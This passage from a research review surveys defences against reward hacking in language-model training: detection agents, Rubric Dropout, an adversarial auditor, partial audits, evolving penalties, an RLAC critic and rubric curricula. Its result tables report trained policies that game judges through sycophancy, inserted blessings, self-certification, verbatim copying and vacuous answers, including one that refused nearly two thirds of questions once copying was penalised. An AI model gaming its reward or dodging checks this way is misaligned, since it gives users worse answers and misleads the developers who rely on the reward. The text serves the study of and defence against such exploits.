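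The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, and with two simpler monitors that examine each training step separately. The errors below are the distances between reported and actual starting steps, summed over the runs each detector caught.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total error (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-Plus | 0 of 6 | 120 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 0 of 6 | 167 |
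| Claude Code with four different models | 0 of 6 | 198 to 420 |
| Step-by-step monitor | 3 of 6 | 217 |
| Step-by-step monitor with access to scores | 3 of 6 | 300 |

The simpler monitors missed all three HealthBench runs. On the three runs they caught, the best version of the agent had a total error of only 102 steps. Giving the monitor access to the scores did not help. This is probably because a single response containing a blessing may look harmless, and the sign of exploitation is that blessings become more common.

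Most of the best agent's error came from the layout run, where it put the start at step 383 instead of 301. That feature spread slowly, and other reasonable thresholds would place the start as late as step 443. The advantage over Claude Code is less certain because there were only six runs. Each run also contained one strong, artificial bias, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm or how well it would separate several habits at once. The agent can help a developer decide what to investigate, but it doesn't change the reward.

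### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", also appear in rubrics for many different prompts, so a policy that starts every answer with a tidy bulleted summary may earn the same points everywhere. Rubric Dropout makes such tricks less dependable by removing a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. It always keeps at least three, and the reward is

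Σ w × g (kept criteria) / Σ w (kept criteria),

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge marks it as met. The judge still marks the whole rubric in one call, so the method adds no judging cost.

All responses in a GRPO group must share one mask, meaning the same selection of kept criteria. Suppose a rubric has six equally weighted criteria, and two essays meet the same four. With separate masks, the program might score the first essay on three criteria it meets and the second on one it meets and two it fails. The scores would be 1 and 1/3, giving advantages of +1 and −1 in a group of two, even though the full rubric rates the essays equally. With a shared mask, the essays always get the same score, so both advantages are zero.

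Randomly dropping criteria changes only the scale of an essay's expected lead, but it makes some leads much less consistent. Suppose an essay is 4 points ahead of its group's average, before the program divides by the total weight, and each criterion has a one-half chance of staying. If the whole lead comes from one criterion, it is 4 half the time and 0 the other half, for an average of 2. If it comes from four criteria worth 1 point each, the average is also 2, but the lead disappears only one time in 16. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore gets a noisier reward than a broad improvement. The researchers offer this as an intuition for why dropout might work, not as an established explanation.

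### What dropout changed

The table shows Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policies, both at their peak and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, peak | Medicine, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

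Dropout raised the late average by up to 7 points in science and up to 3 points in medicine, where the largest gain was for a 4-billion-parameter policy. In both subjects and at all three model sizes, it also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected.

But the policies still got worse with dropout. In science, the score fell from its peak by 21.5 points without dropout, by 18.0 with 30% dropout and by 16.4 with 50%. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have given a score of 67.5, about ten points above the best late average with dropout. The peaks differed little, so dropout mainly slowed the damage from training too long. This still helps a developer who can't afford a reference judge and doesn't know when to stop, and the benefit lasted in the runs that were extended to two full passes through the data.

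Dropout works less well when two criteria cover nearly the same thing, because one may remain when the other is dropped. If each is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped together only a quarter of the time. Dropping them as a block raises this to half. Block dropout improved the reference judge's scores further in both subjects and at every model size.

Dropping too many criteria can also hurt. With 60% dropout, the late average in medicine was half a point lower than with no dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes a good answer. A different method, which gives more weight to criteria on which the group's responses differ, did even worse, with a late average of 27.0, possibly because those are the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

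### Penalties, ensembles and an auditor

Drift penalties, length penalties and ensembles are meant to limit exploitation without checking each response for it. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several defences with a new one of their own. They used scalar reward models, so the results may not carry over to generative judges.

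One experiment measured sycophancy, here how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. Another measured how much longer a model's responses became. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 |
| PPO without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 |
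| Drift penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 |
| Reward model that separates length from quality | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 |

The drift penalty reduced sycophancy but lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points. The ensemble, which averages the scores of several separately trained reward models, reduced sycophancy further but lowered helpfulness by 12.3 points. It also requires a developer to train and run every model, and averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share. The five-judge vote in Yue and Vance's experiments couldn't remove shared biases either.

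Controlling length doesn't necessarily fix a response's other problems. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it recovered little of the quality the medical policy had lost.

Beigi and colleagues' defence starts by training a "hacker" model to earn high scores from a fixed reward model. An auditor, which is a small neural network, learns to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good responses by their patterns of activity inside the reward model. The hacker also earns reward for fooling the auditor, so each has to adapt to the other. When the real policy trains, its reward is

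reward model's score × (auditor's probability that the response is genuine)^γ,

where γ sets how strict the auditor is. With γ at 1, a response that scores 8 keeps 7.2 points if the probability is 0.9, but only 0.8 if the probability is 0.1.

The auditor kept sycophancy close to its original rate with almost no loss of helpfulness. In the sycophancy experiment, GPT-4o preferred responses from the policy trained with the auditor to the starting model's 71.8% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO without a defence. This is evidence that the auditor improved responses as well as reducing exploits, although it comes from another language model. The method needs access to the reward model's internal activity, which a developer doesn't have when the judge is available only through another company's service. Beigi and colleagues also checked the auditor's examples of good responses against known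 measures of success, which don't exist for essays.

### Fixes that open another exploit

A penalty can stop one exploit and make another more rewarding. Nagori and colleagues reported in November 2026 that a format penalty raised verbatim copying from 0.27 to 0.99. They trained models with word-overlap rewards, which compare a response's words with those of another text, so the result is only indirect evidence about judges.

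*Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) found a similar problem with a reward closer to a judge's score. Qwen3.5-9B answered questions from source documents, and an automated checker rewarded statements that the documents supported. Copied sentences are nearly always supported, so copying led to high rewards.

| Training | Reward | Copied | Vacuous | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 18.1% | 0.0% |
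| GRPO with a drift penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 28.5% | 14.7% |
| GRPO with a copying penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 67.4% | 64.5% |

The drift penalty held copying at the starting model's level, but answers became shorter and less informative. With the copying penalty, the policy copied little but refused nearly two thirds of the questions. The reward stayed above 90 in both cases, so a developer monitoring only the reward would have missed both problems.

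GRPO contributes to the problem by giving a whole answer one advantage, so a high reward reinforces copied and empty sentences along with useful ones. The paper proposes giving credit to individual sentences instead, so that only the useful ones are reinforced. This resembles the fault weighting for web applications, but it depends on a checker that can classify each sentence correctly.

Drift penalties also failed to stop exploitation in the Meta and Yale study, and in *Wrong the Same Way* a strong one reduced accuracy.

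### When an audit is too small

A developer could also run a resource-intensive checker on only some of the responses that a less intensive one has passed. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested this on programming tasks. If an uncaught exploit earns a reward of 1, and audits catch a tenth of exploits and change their reward to 0, exploits still earn 0.9 on average, while an ordinary failure earns 0. A caught exploit would have to receive a reward of −9 to bring that average down to 0.

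The experiments confirm that correcting the reward may not be enough. With eight groups of responses audited per step, the hacking rate late in training was 46.4% when the audit only replaced the weaker checker's verdict with the better one's, and 0.04% when it also penalised the exploits it caught. The audited groups were those with the fewest passes, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that a wrongly accepted response gets its largest advantage on hard problems.

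Auditing more of the passed solutions also reduced hacking. Auditing a tenth of them left hacking at 40% to 45% late in training, while auditing a fifth kept it below 0.3%. When only a tenth were audited, a heavier penalty of 11.5 points limited hacking temporarily. The rate was 2.0% around step 20 and 10.2% by step 40, then rose to 44.9% within ten steps after the researchers resumed training with a fresh optimizer.

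GRPO's rescaling may explain why a larger penalty doesn't make up for missing audits. In a group of eight, no advantage can fall below about −2.65, however large the penalty. For essays, an audit would use a stronger judge, so it would catch only the exploits that this judge recognises.

### Writing criteria against known exploits

When a developer knows how the policy is hacking the reward, the simplest response is to add a criterion that forbids it. *OnlineRubrics*, described above, finds new criteria by comparing pairs of responses. *EvoRS* (2026) uses an agent to examine the policy's recent responses and revise the reward during training.

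In one writing run, the agent noticed responses that claimed false authority or certified their own quality. It added a guard at step 15 and adjusted it at step 20. The new reward was

final reward = base reward × guard.

An essay with a base reward of 0.9 and a guard value of 0.2 would receive 0.18. Under a weighted sum, high scores on other criteria could offset the fault. In another case, the agent found that nearly all the responses in a role-playing group scored within about 0.01 of each other, although they continued the scene in materially different ways. It found that the reward lacked a criterion for whether the response followed from the latest events in the scene. Repairing the reward can therefore give the policy something useful to learn as well as remove an exploit.

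New penalties also need to be checked for overlap. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) has a model compare each proposed penalty with the existing list and reject it if the behaviours overlap. Otherwise, the policy could lose points several times for one habit. For example, if self-praise, self-certification and calling an argument "thorough" each had a separate penalty, a single sentence might be penalised more than an invented statistic.

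All these methods respond to exploits that have already appeared, and a judge has to check every response for those exploits. The policy may then find another exploit, as it did when Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern with the highest exposure.

### A critic that looks for one mistake

A critic trained alongside the policy can keep looking for new faults. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026), the policy writes a short biography and the critic picks one claim that is probably false. An external program, FactScore, checks that claim against Wikipedia. If the claim is false, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0; if it is true, the rewards are reversed.

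A biography passes only if it survives the check most likely to expose a mistake, so the critic doesn't have to list every fact. As the policy stops making one kind of error, the critic has to find another. Both models train with DPO on pairs of successful and unsuccessful outputs.

After this training, 88.9% of the facts in Qwen3-8B's eight-sentence biographies were correct, compared with 65.3% before training and 72.3% after training with a scalar reward model. Training that checked every fact reached 86.7% but took about 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. It also led to more incorrect claims per biography than training with the critic (3.84 versus 3.03), though slightly more correct ones too.

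FactScore supplied the training reward and also measured the final accuracy, so the accuracy result isn't an independent test. The policy could have learned to exploit mistakes in FactScore's checks, and those exploits would raise the measured accuracy. A check against Wikipedia is still much harder for the policy to influence than a judge's general impression. The method could be used to reduce invented statistics in an essay, but no external program can determine whether the essay is engaging.

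### Adding criteria during training

The strongest evidence of better writing comes from Rubric Curriculum RL, the method used in Motwani and colleagues' fiction experiment. A frozen copy of the starting model, Qwen3-4B, compares every pair of stories within a group on one criterion, and a story's reward is its share of wins. Every 100 steps, the method adds a new criterion to the reward and gives it half the total weight. The older criteria split the other half equally.

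At step 350 there are four criteria, so the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6. If a story in a group of eight wins six of its seven comparisons on the newest criterion and three of seven on each older one, its reward is

1/2 × 6/7 + 3 × 1/6 × 3/7 = 9/14, or about 0.64.

Improving on the new criterion immediately raises the policy's reward, but getting worse on the old ones still lowers it.

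Human readers preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. People are less likely to fall for tricks that work on the training judge, Qwen3-4B. Most of the other methods rely on grades from language models, which may reward the same tricks.

Model-graded tests suggest that the method also keeps improving the model for longer than a fixed rubric does. On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the win rate over the starting model reached about 75% by step 1,300, averaged over five runs. With a fixed rubric and a separate score for each story, the win rate levelled off early at 55% to 65%, although the training reward kept rising almost to its maximum. The advantage was much smaller on another writing benchmark, where the method scored 80.9, the fixed rubric 80.3 and the starting model 77.0.

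The method needs many comparisons, though no new human labels or stronger judge. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so with four criteria the judge makes 112 comparisons for each prompt. Using a small judge reduces the compute required, but the number of comparisons still grows with the number of criteria.

The 70.5% figure compares the finished policy with the starting model, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the growing rubric contributed. The fixed-rubric policy differed in two ways, because it used separate scores and its criteria never changed. A test with human readers could separate these effects by comparing two policies trained on the same pairwise judgements, one with all the criteria from the start and the other with new criteria every 100 steps.
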